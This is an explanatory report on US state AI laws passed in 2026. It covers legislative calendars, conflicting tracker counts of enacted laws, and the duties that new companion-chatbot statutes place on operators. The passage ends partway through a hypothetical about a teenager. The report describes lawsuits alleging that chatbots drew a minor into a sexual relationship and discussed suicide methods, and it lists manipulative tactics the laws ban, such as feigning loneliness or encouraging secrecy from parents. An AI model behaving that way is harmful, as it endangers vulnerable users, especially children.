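# US state AI laws passed between May and August 2026

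## How do US states make AI law, and what had they passed before 2026?

US state AI laws are statutes that regulate how artificial intelligence is developed, sold and used. They range from criminal penalties for making fake nude pictures to safety duties for the few companies that train the most powerful models. Congress had passed no general AI statute by the end of 2025, and much of the American law written specifically for AI came from the states. A midyear review published in September 2026 reported that state legislatures had sped up between May and August of that year and had targeted the most potentially harmful uses of AI. Judging these claims requires knowing how a bill becomes law, when legislatures sit and what they had already passed.

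### From bill to law

A legislator introduces a state bill in one of two chambers, usually a house and a senate (Nebraska has a single chamber). The details vary, but the Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law* describes a fairly typical sequence. A committee studies the bill, hears from the public, and may approve, rewrite or reject the bill. If the committee does nothing, the bill goes no further. If the committee approves the bill, with or without changes, the full chamber debates it, may amend it, and votes on it. The second chamber then repeats these steps, and both must agree on one text before the bill reaches the governor.

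The governor can sign the bill or veto it. In Washington State, a two-thirds vote of both houses overrides a veto. According to LegiScan's *Governor Deadlines & Effective Dates*, a bill the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law in most states once the governor's deadline passes, but in some, including New York, it dies by "pocket veto" if the session has ended. The governor of Illinois has 60 days to act, so a bill that passes at the end of May may not become law until late July or August.

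An enacted law is therefore a bill that both chambers have passed and that the governor has signed or allowed to become law. It may not take effect for some time. MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates* shows that July 1 is the most common default effective date. In California and Oregon the default is January 1 of the following year, and New York's legislators generally have to write a date into each bill. Legislators can also choose a much later date to give companies and agencies time to prepare.

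Some statutes leave the details to a state agency, whose regulations then bind companies much as the statute does. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes two examples, the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions and New Jersey's draft rules under its privacy act.

### The legislative calendar

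Most state legislatures sit for only part of the year. Andrews, in a 2017 primer for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), counted 28 states whose constitutions limit the length of the session and five that limit it by statute. A few others limit it indirectly. Iowa, for example, pays its legislators a daily allowance for only the first 100 or 110 days. Legislatures have long met in winter and spring. Historians believe Minnesota's schedule was meant to suit part-time legislators who farmed, the Star Tribune reports.

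Based on the dates in NCSL's *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026), 21 state legislatures had ended their regular sessions before May 2026, and 36 had by June 30. Another four, including Texas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years. The remaining ten were still in session after June 30, and several of them, such as New York and Illinois, are formally in session all year.

California's legislature finishes late because the state constitution gives it until August 31 in even-numbered years to pass ordinary bills, with exceptions for elections, taxes and urgent measures (California Budget & Policy Center). The California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) set aside August 17 to 31 for floor sessions, with almost no committee meetings. The governor then had until September 30 to sign or veto the bills, and the new statutes take effect on January 1, 2027 unless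 they provide otherwise. Most California bills passed in the last days of August 2026 were therefore not yet law when the month ended.

In odd-numbered years the same rush comes in September. NCSL's *2025 Legislative Session Calendar* (2025) lists September 13 as the end of California's 2025 session. A count of bills passed from May through August will therefore include the final two weeks of California's session in 2026 but not in 2025, even if legislators are equally active in both years.

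### Federal limits and state enforcement

State lawmaking is limited by preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) examines earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and finds that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it set aside with a federal rule, and has rarely taken over a whole policy area. In 2025 the House of Representatives tried a different approach, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to a Cato Institute article. In December, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to target state AI laws.

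The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to forbid or compel speech, so courts may strike down state rules on AI-made pictures, on what a chatbot may say, and even on mandatory notices. In 2025, New York passed a law requiring businesses to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged the law under the First Amendment. The case was before a federal appeals court in early 2026, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

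Section 230, a federal provision enacted in 1996, shields online services from liability for content that somebody else provided. Courts have also read it as preempting laws that would impose such liability (Brannon and Holmes, *Section 230*, 2024). When the Congressional Research Service published *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, courts had not decided whether a chatbot's answer counts as somebody else's content. One view is that the program composes the answer, so its provider is responsible for it. The opposing view is that the program only rearranges other people's material at a user's request, somewhat like a search engine.

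A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, often enforces its laws and can investigate a company and sue it on the public's behalf. Some AI statutes widen these powers. Gluck and colleagues note that Texas's 2025 act lets the attorney general demand information about a system's data sources and safeguards, including information that the act does not otherwise require of the company. A private right of action lets harmed people sue for themselves, so enforcement no longer depends on one office's budget and priorities.

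### What the states had passed by the end of 2025

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives 635 for 2024 and 1,208 for 2025, by which time every state had at least one. The number of laws enacted rose more slowly, from 99 in 2024 to 145 in 2025, so the share of bills that became law fell from about 16 to 12 percent.

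These totals also depend heavily on what each tracker counts as an AI bill. MultiState includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Gluck and colleagues, who looked only for bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, found 210 in 2025. They described 20 as enacted, though nine of those still awaited a governor's decision. NCSL counted about 100 measures adopted or enacted in 38 states, according to the Cato Institute article. All three counts of enacted measures for 2025 are defensible, but the largest is about seven times the smallest. Comparisons over time are safe only within one tracker's series, and even those can mislead because some bills carry over from one year to the next. Of the 44 states that were entering the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over, so a bill that passed in 2026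 may appear among the introductions of 2025.

Most of the laws placed few duties on AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 laws for the year. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), 27 contained no mandates, and 22 placed mandates only on the public sector. The remaining 28, about a fifth, placed specific duties on private businesses that develop or use AI. Deepfakes were also a focus in 2024. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, in which 22 states passed laws that year against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery and 17 passed laws on AI in political advertising.

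Colorado went much further in 2024. Its AI Act, SB 205, imposed duties on both the developers and the users of software that helps make "consequential" decisions about people, in fields such as housing, employment, health care and education. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he had reservations about its scope. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026, and it later rewrote the act before that date.

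The best-known laws of 2025 came from California and New York and covered companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship, and frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. California's SB 243 requires operators to remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is artificial. New York's chatbot law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to direct the user to crisis services. The two states' frontier model laws, the first in the country, require developers to report on safety.

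### Broad laws and narrow laws

Colorado's original act is the standard example of a broad law. It listed important decisions and applied the same framework to any AI system that played a substantial part in one of them, whether it screened tenants or sorted patients. Laws of this type often call such systems "high-risk". A narrow law covers one use, one kind of product or one small group of companies. Illinois passed a narrow law, HB 3773, in the same year as Colorado's act. Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) describes it as focused on algorithmic discrimination in employment. Either statute could protect a job applicant rejected by a biased program, but of the two, only Colorado's could protect a tenant rejected the same way.

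That gap is one reason to write a broad law. Nobody can list in advance every setting in which software will judge people, and a law organized around decisions does not need a new bill for each one. Breadth also allowed Colorado to regulate the firms that supply the software. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that under ordinary discrimination law, liability typically comes after the harm and falls mainly on the employer or landlord, while the software supplier is harder to sue. Colorado's act would have required the supplier to document its system and take reasonable care against discrimination before anyone used it.

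Opponents, chiefly industry and free-market groups, warned that such duties would stifle innovation, and some likened them to the European Union's AI Act. Civil society groups replied that Colorado's act was significantly narrower than the European one. The opponents mostly prevailed. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas scaled back its version before passing it. Connecticut's senate passed a much reduced bill that did not become law. Gluck and colleagues found that no state enacted a new standalone framework for high-risk AI in 2025, although several adapted existing laws and some borrowed Colorado's definitions.

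Narrow bills drew support from both parties. They are easier to explain, and a company can more easily tell whether one applies to it. But a collection of narrow laws leaves gaps, and their definitions can differ. Maine's chatbot law covers software that simulates human conversation and interaction. New York's definition of an AI companion adds features such as remembering earlier exchanges and asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. A customer-service bot could easily meet Maine's definition but not New York's.

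A narrow law can still be strict. Illinois's HB 1806, passed in 2025, bars anyone from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, which is much stricter than requiring a notice. Narrow laws also address harms of very different severity. Oregon's 2025 law bars AI agents from using titles such as "registered nurse", while the frontier-model laws, which apply to very few companies, concern catastrophes. A move toward narrow laws therefore would not show whether states were targeting the most dangerous uses.

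States were already moving toward narrow bills when the 2026 sessions opened. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that broad, cross-sector proposals were even rarer than in the previous term, while legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 bills about chatbots.

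## Did the states pass AI laws faster between May and August 2026?

More AI bills became law in the late spring of 2026 than in the winter, as the legislative calendar would suggest. The best available count does not show that states passed them faster than in 2025. No published review matching the September 2026 description has been found, so it is unknown who wrote it, what it counted or which earlier period it used for comparison. Two publications come close. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a law firm advisory, has "midyear review" in its subtitle, but it appeared on June 18, before half of the May-to-August period had passed. One of MultiState's *Weekly Updates*, dated September 11, matches the month and describes momentum shifting back to the states, but it expects the resurgence in 2027.

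### The count at midyear

The closest to a like-for-like comparison comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counted both years itself, up to the same date. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director (Brennen, 2026), reports 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026, down about 10 percent from 121 by July 1, 2025. The states enacted 159 in all of 2025, so 38 of them, or about 24 percent, came after July 1. If they enact another 38 in the second half of 2026, the year will end at 147. To match 2025 they would need 50, nearly a third more than in the second half of that year.

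The number of states fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, so the average number of laws per enacting state rose from 3.1 to 3.8. Part of the fall comes from the legislative calendar. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold one session every two years, as MultiState notes, and none had a regular session in 2026. If all four were among the 39 states of 2025, they account for four of the ten states lost. At that year's average of about three laws each, they would also account for about 12 laws, the whole gap between the two midyear totals. This is only a rough estimate because Brennen gives no figures for individual states, but the states that could legislate in both years may have passed about as many AI laws in 2026 as in 2025.

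Of the 21 states without a new AI law on July 1, ten were still in session and four had legislatures that did not meet. The legislatures of the other seven had finished without enacting an AI law, unless a governor signed one late. Federal pressure may have discouraged some of them, though Brennen found no simple partisan pattern. Among states where one party holds the governorship and both chambers, 61 percent of the Republican ones and 69 percent of the Democratic ones had enacted an AI law.

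Later national totals are scarce. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), which announced a survey by the Computer & Communications Industry Association on December 1, names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states but gives no number of laws. Brennen's center publishes a full-year summary every December, and the 2026 edition will be the most direct check on whether the second half of the year made up the difference.

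### Early 2026 as the baseline

The pace of new state AI laws clearly rose after the first months of the year, but the rise began before May. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from the legislative tracker Plural Policy, reports six AI laws signed by mid-March and 25 by April 23, an increase of nearly four a week. By then, another 27 bills had passed both chambers and were on their way to governors. If governors signed most of them in May, those laws would raise the May-to-August count even though legislatures had passed them before May.

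The law firm Orrick's running list of state AI laws also grew before the summer, from more than 160 laws in December 2025 (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2025) to more than 200 by May 2026 (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). Both figures are round, so the increase of about 40 is approximate.

States passed laws on one subject, companion chatbots, a good deal faster after April, according to MultiState's tracker. On May 1, MultiState named four states that had enacted such laws in 2026 (Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington), in addition to California and New York, which had acted in 2025. By June 26 it counted twelve states, so at least six more had joined in eight weeks, compared with four in the first four months of the year.

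A rise in late spring would also be expected in an ordinary year, because legislatures tend to pass many of their bills in the last weeks of a session and governors sign them afterwards. Most of the 2026 sessions were over by the end of June, so final votes and signatures were bound to cluster in April, May and June. Almost any late spring would look like a surge compared with January and February.

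MultiState's own view of the year is harder to reconcile with the numbers. In its September 11 update, MultiState said that state AI regulation had stalled in early 2026 under federal pressure and industry opposition, but was about to pick up again. Yet in March, its *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) had described state AI legislation as still trending upward. The March statement was probably about the volume of bills, which ranged from study committees to duties on developers. The September statement was probably about the strength of regulation, since one of its examples was Colorado's decision to scale back its law on biased algorithms. A state can pass many small AI laws without strengthening its regulation of AI overall.

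MultiState expected a resurgence mostly for political reasons: growing public concern over AI incidents and data centers, inaction in Congress, and federal threats that had led to little. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, a trade-press article from about the same time, described lobbyists giving up on blocking state rules and asking for consistent ones instead. Both accounts may well be right about the direction of politics, but neither measures how many laws the states enacted between May and August.

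### The same months of 2025

The fairest test would compare the laws enacted from May through August 2026 with those enacted in the same months of 2025. Brennen's figures run from January to July 1, so they include four earlier months and leave out July and August. Brennen also gives no figure for the end of April, so it is unclear whether the states sped up or slowed down in May and June. If they trailed 2025 by 20 laws at the end of April, a gap of 12 on July 1 would mean that they enacted eight more laws in May and June than a year earlier. But they could just as easily have kept level with 2025 through April and fallen behind afterwards.

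In mid-June, the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump had warned them not to. This claim is compatible with Brennen's lower count if it means that states were still adding AI laws, but it is wrong if it means that they were enacting more than in the first half of 2025.

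Few state legislatures meet in July and August. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a newsletter from a health care consultancy, listed only seven states as still in session. California was by far the most important of them for AI, and its calendar distorts any comparison of these four months between years. Miller (2026), in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, reported on September 1 that the legislature had approved more than 20 AI bills. MultiState, using a wider definition, tracked 96 bills and found that fewer than half had passed both chambers. In 2025, the session ended in mid-September, and MultiState, in *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* (2025), expected more than a dozen AI bills to reach the governor that month.

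If a review counted bills by the date they passed the legislature, this difference alone could make it look as though states had sped up when their pace hadn't changed. Extending the 2025 period to mid-September would remove most of the distortion. Counting bills by the date they were signed would also remove most of it, since California's governor decides on these bills after the end of August in both years.

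### Passage, signature or effective date

The number of AI laws counted between May and August 2026 depends on whether a tracker uses the date of passage, signature or effect. California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which requires human review before an employer dismisses someone based on an AI system's output, falls within the period only by date of passage. Legislators had passed it by August 31. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, when he acted on a wave of technology bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*.

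The same choice affects bills from Illinois and New York, the two other large states that were active in these months. Illinois passed SB 315, its frontier model bill, in late May. Brennen's July 1 total omits it because the governor had not yet signed it, but by late September MultiState described it as enacted. Its audit requirement does not start until January 2028. New York's legislature passed a group of AI bills by mid-June, covering chatbots, pricing and the effect of AI on jobs, but Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on them. A count based on signing dates could therefore record these bills as December laws.

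Which date to use depends on the purpose. The date a bill passed best shows how fast legislators worked, which is what the September claim was about. The date it was signed best shows what became law, and most trackers use it. The effective date matters most to companies.

### Why the trackers' totals do not subtract

Comparing Plural Policy's count with Brennen's is not a reliable way to measure whether states passed laws faster, because nothing suggests that the two trackers count the same things. Plural Policy counted 25 laws as of April 23, and Brennen counted 109 as of July 1. The difference would be 84 laws in ten weeks, or more than eight a week, twice the pace of early spring. Even for 2025, a finished year, Brennen's center counted almost 60 more laws than NCSL.

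| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | AI laws enacted, without data centers | 121 by July 1; 159 in the year | 109 by July 1 |
| MultiState | AI laws enacted, including studies and self-driving cars | 144 in the year | no total |
| Plural Policy, relayed by Intelligibberish | AI bills signed | no total | 25 by April 23 |
| Orrick | All state AI laws on its list, whatever their year | more than 160 in December | more than 200 in May |

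Totals also depend on when the laws are counted. MultiState counted 136 laws for 2025 in *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*, published in late autumn, and raised the figure to 144 after the last signatures of December. Comparing that full-year total with a partial count for 2026 would make 2026 look misleadingly slow.

Counts of bills are even less useful for measuring pace, partly because most bills fail. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported more than 800 AI bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia by March 20, citing NCSL's tracker. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reported more than 1,500 in 45 states as most sessions were ending. The second count is higher partly because it was made later and partly because it defines AI bills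 differently, but the two figures alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

Some sources also misreport the figures they cite. Plural Policy's report covered nineteen new laws, which Intelligibberish places in eight states. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) cites that report, but its title gives nineteen as the number of states.

The trackers agree much more closely when they count laws on a narrow subject. Brennen counted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products by July 1, Engine counted at least a dozen, and MultiState counted twelve states with such laws. The figures are similar even though MultiState counted states rather than laws. Trackers can easily recognize a law that regulates chatbots, but they may disagree about whether a budget line for a state agency's software is an AI law.

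### What the new laws are about

The second claim, that the laws target the most potentially harmful uses of AI, is better supported, though the trend started well before May. Observers with different interests described the same move away from broad laws. Levy wrote that lawmakers returned with more targeted bills after governors blocked broader ones, and Engine saw them turning to specific products and uses. Miller found that California's August package contained sector-specific restrictions rather than a general law. The law firm Wiley, in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), saw a growing focus on "high-impact use cases" such as employment decisions.

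The laws mostly respond to injuries that somebody can describe, such as a child encouraged to self-harm or a patient wrongly refused treatment. Besides the 14 chatbot laws, Brennen counted at least six that restrict how health insurers use AI. States also enacted laws on AI in mental health care, nonconsensual sexual images and prices set with the help of AI. Minnesota banned online services from offering nudification tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. Colorado and Connecticut passed rules on software used in hiring.

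Their share of the 109 laws is unclear because Brennen gives totals for only a few subjects. Chatbot and health insurance laws together number about 20, or less than a fifth.

States were already focusing on specific harms before May. In early February, MultiState reported that lawmakers had set aside sweeping frameworks in favor of practical questions about how companies build and use AI. Nearly half of the 2025 AI laws in MultiState's count dealt with one specific harm, deepfakes. The harms that drew attention changed in 2026, and attention to chatbots grew fastest.

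Some of the year's AI laws do not concern harmful uses. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of whether outside bodies could assess AI systems, and Tennessee's SB 1700 orders one on how to regulate chatbots. Connecticut's SB 5 provides for a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Education laws often promote AI. MultiState's October review of schools includes an Alabama law that adds AI to the graduation requirements and a Tennessee requirement to train teachers in it by 2028. A tracker that includes such laws measures legislative interest in AI as well as concern about its dangers.

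Data center laws are the largest group of this kind, and Brennen excludes them from the 109. States had enacted 28 by July 1, compared with 27 a year earlier and 37 in all of 2025. Including them brings the midyear total to 137, down about 7 percent from 148 a year earlier. For about 15 years, state data center laws did little except grant tax breaks, but many of the new ones restrict or supervise data centers. Oklahoma requires electric companies to set rates that make large customers cover the costs they cause, Alabama has its utility regulator review contracts for large users, and Idaho limits where data centers can buy water for cooling. Washington and Maine cut back tax exemptions. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, which the governor vetoed, and New York's was awaiting a decision in July. These laws address harms, chiefly higher electricity bills and pressure on water supplies,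 that data centers would cause whatever their computers were used for.

Sorting laws by subject is also difficult because one law can cover several. Connecticut's SB 5 contains chatbot rules, a duty to tell job applicants about AI, protection for whistleblowers at frontier model companies, and the sandbox. It counts as one law in the year's total, and a tracker that lists each law under a single subject won't show most of what it does.

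Whether the laws target the most harmful uses depends on whether that means injuries that already reach ordinary people or the worst that could happen. Chatbots, sexual deepfakes and insurance denials are sensible priorities under the first definition. Frontier models should come first under the second, but few states acted on them. Illinois passed the only new state law of 2026 modeled on the safety acts of California and New York, and California's legislature passed two bills on outside auditors. Colorado's SB 189 shows why a count of laws is a poor guide to how much protection people have. It was passed and signed in May, so it adds to the period's total whether laws are counted by passage or signing. It covers decisions about jobs, housing and health care, but it replaced a stricter law that had never taken effect.

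## What must companion chatbots now do, especially for children?

Companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI lawmaking in 2026, and the laws are very similar. They place most duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available. The operator must remind users that they are talking to software, respond when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and protect minors from sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that prolong use.

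Many of the new duties do not start until 2027, on January 1 in Washington, Oregon and Colorado and on July 1 in Georgia and Idaho. California's older law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026). Of the 2026 laws examined here, only Colorado's HB 1263 and California's SB 1119 passed between May and August. The legislatures of Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia passed theirs before May.

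### The cases that moved legislators

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, and the complaint alleged that one of the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Both complaints described specific behavior that a legislature could prohibit, though a complaint does not prove that a chatbot caused a death. California's SB 1119 is called "Adam's Law".

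A law limited to products sold as companions might have covered Character.AI, which offers companionship, but not ChatGPT, a general assistant.

MultiState links the 2026 laws to incidents of this kind. In the findings of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), legislators accept that companion chatbots may offer benefits such as accessible emotional support. But they worry that the software can imitate empathy and affection in long, personal conversations, and that minors may become dependent on it or that it may reinforce their harmful thoughts. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's bill, argued that these systems, unlike a real person, have no legal duty to consider a user's well-being, as reported in The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* (2026).

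### Which chatbots are covered

A user can treat almost any chatbot as a friend, so legislators had to decide which products to regulate. Washington's definition is based on what the software can do, and covers an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The operator doesn't have to intend or advertise the system as a companion, so a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations could easily qualify. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes the same point about broad definitions, noting that people often use all-purpose services such as ChatGPT as companions.

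The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a narrower definition, based on how the software behaves. It covers only systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) uses almost the same test. An assistant that remembers its users but never asks about their feelings unprompted would probably fall outside both laws, even if a teenager confided in it every night.

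Colorado starts with the broadest definition and narrows it through exemptions. HB 1263 covers any AI system that is open to the general public and primarily simulates human conversation, according to the bill's official page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added an exemption for chatbot features inside other software, provided that they do not simulate emotional companionship. Social media features do not qualify, so a writing aid in a word processor would be exempt but a chatbot in a social network would not.

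Small differences in wording decide whether a customer-service bot is covered. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for customer service, even if it sounds human. Georgia exempts a customer-service bot if it does not sustain a relationship across interactions, or if its makers did not design it to elicit emotional attachment. In Washington, a customer-service bot appears to lose its exemption if it both sustains a relationship and produces output likely to elicit emotional responses. An airline's bot that remembers a passenger and apologizes warmly for a delay would be exempt in Oregon and probably in Georgia, but its status in Washington would be open to dispute. Colorado exempts output on a "narrow and discrete topic", which the state's draft rules explain as a bounded task such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment.

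In Georgia, Washington and Oregon, a chatbot inside a larger platform is covered if it meets the definition and no exemption applies. Whiteboard Advisors' *State Policymakers Move to Regulate AI Chatbots, Companions* (2026) singles out Georgia's bill because it has no exemption for such chatbots, which would put companies such as Meta and Google in scope, and Engine makes a similar observation. The Washington and Oregon statutes have no general exemption of that kind either.

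### Reminders and crisis protocols

Washington and Georgia require a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. Oregon requires a notice only where a reasonable person would think the chatbot is human. It also requires a reminder for minors at least every three hours, with a suggestion that they take a break. Idaho and Nebraska also require three-hour reminders only for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). That review lists Georgia among the states with three-hour reminders for all users but omits its hourly rule for minors.

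Colorado has proposed more demanding rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the attorney general's office proposed on August 11, 2026, would require chatbots to show minors a notice throughout the conversation, in type at least as large as any other text on the interface. On a device without a screen, the notice would play at intervals, louder than the conversation. Adults would get a notice at their first interaction each day and then every three hours, unless it stayed on the screen. Opening a new chat would not necessarily restart the three-hour period, because the draft treats a continuing exchange as one interaction even if it runs across several threads or chatbot characters.

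A teenager may become attached to a chatbot despite reminders that it is software. The crisis protocols address the danger more directly. Washington bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, including eating disorders. The protocol must refer the user to a crisis service and include reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Georgia's law also covers eating disorders and requires escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. According to MultiState, Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the duty to users who express an intent to harm others.

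Oregon's law goes into more clinical detail, requiring operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts and to draw on clinical best practice in deciding what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing them after a referral. Colorado's draft rules give examples of methods that would count as evidence-based, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of screening questions. Clinicians developed such tools to assess patients. Applying them to thousands of casual conversations is harder because a joke, a song lyric and a real plan can contain the same words.

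Operators in Washington, Oregon and Georgia must also publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Colorado's operators will report to the Department of Law from July 1, 2027, and the department will post the reports online, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). A high count may mean that a service has many users in distress or that it detects them well, and a low count may mean that it misses them.

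### Extra protection for minors

All four statutes restrict sexual content for minors. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue. Georgia's statute also covers statements that sexually objectify the user and role-play of romance between an adult and a minor. Colorado requires a protocol under which the chatbot stops engaging when a prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor.

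The rules on emotional manipulation are newer. Washington lists eight techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, including prompting a minor to return for companionship, offering excessive praise to deepen attachment, imitating a romantic partner, and encouraging secrecy from parents. A chatbot also may not feign loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave, or present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Georgia has a similar list. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says California's 2025 law has weaker rules on manipulative engagement and warns companies not to assume that compliance in California is enough elsewhere.

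Oregon and Georgia also restrict variable rewards, which are unpredictable prizes like those that keep people playing slot machines. Colorado prohibits points or rewards that encourage minors to engage with the chatbot, and its draft rules give leaderboards, badges and login streaks as examples.

Most of these duties call for "reasonable measures", so a violation depends on whether the operator tried hard enough, and a single bad reply does not prove one. Colorado's draft rules would have officials consider whether the operator tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, repeated the tests after updating the model, and fixed the weaknesses it found. The standard is higher for sexual content, where the operator must take every "technically feasible" measure that the law requires. Under the draft, the alternatives officials may consider include substantially altering the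 service or not deploying it.

The draft would also turn off two features by default on minors' accounts, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and the use of a minor's data to train it. Turning off memory makes it harder for a chatbot to simulate a relationship, but also harder to detect that a user has mentioned self-harm three times in a week. The draft allows operators to keep the minimum data they need to safeguard a minor, which should prevent the limit on memory from making minors less safe.

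Some laws also involve parents. Georgia requires operators to offer tools that let a minor or a parent manage screen time, limit notifications and disable relationship features. Colorado requires tools for privacy and account settings. Both states also restrict chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

| Law | Signed in 2026 | Duties begin | When the rules for minors apply | Notice for minors | Enforcement |
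|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | March 24 | January 1, 2027 | Operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Start, then hourly | Consumer protection law, including private lawsuits |
| Oregon SB 1546 | March 31 | January 1, 2027 | Operator knows or has reason to believe it | Disclosure, then at least every three hours | Private lawsuits only |
| Georgia SB 540 | May 11 | July 1, 2027 | Operator knows or should have known; for many duties, also if the chatbot is directed to minors | Start, then hourly | Attorney general |
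| Colorado HB 1263 | May 29 | January 1, 2027 | Operator must estimate every user's age | Constant on-screen notice, in the draft rules | Attorney general |

Oregon and Washington both let users sue, but they set damages differently. An injured user in Oregon can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the attorney general has no enforcement role there. Washington sets no fixed sum, but a court can triple a plaintiff's actual damages, according to Morgan Lewis. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) shows that Washington's governor signed its law a week before Oregon's was signed, although Engine calls Oregon's the first chatbot law with a private right of action.

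Georgia's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each affected user. A knowing failure that affected ten users for ten days could cost as much as $1 million. For some less serious first violations, the attorney general may give the operator 30 days to fix the problem. In Colorado, the bill the House passed set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and treated each unlawful output as a separate violation, according to BillSponsor (2026), a legislative tracker. The official summary of the enacted law does not include that figure.

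Idaho's S 1297, like Nebraska's law, requires a crisis protocol and restricts what a chatbot may do with minors. It passed the Senate 21 to 12 and the House 54 to 12, according to PolicyRisk's *Idaho S 1297* (2026). The governor signed it on March 31.

### A 15-year-old in three states

Suppose that in August 2027, when the laws of Washington, Oregon and Georgia are all in force, a 15-year-old who gave their real age at sign-up tells a companion chatbot about thoughts of self-harm. The chatbot remembers past conversations, asks unprompted about the user's feelings and regularly talks about personal matters, so it meets all three laws' definitions.

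In Washington, the operator's system must recognize the message and respond, automatically or through a person, with a referral to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline or text line. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing methods. If the teenager writes "don't tell my mother", the operator's safeguards should keep the chatbot from encouraging secrecy. The chatbot continues to remind the teenager every hour that it is not human.

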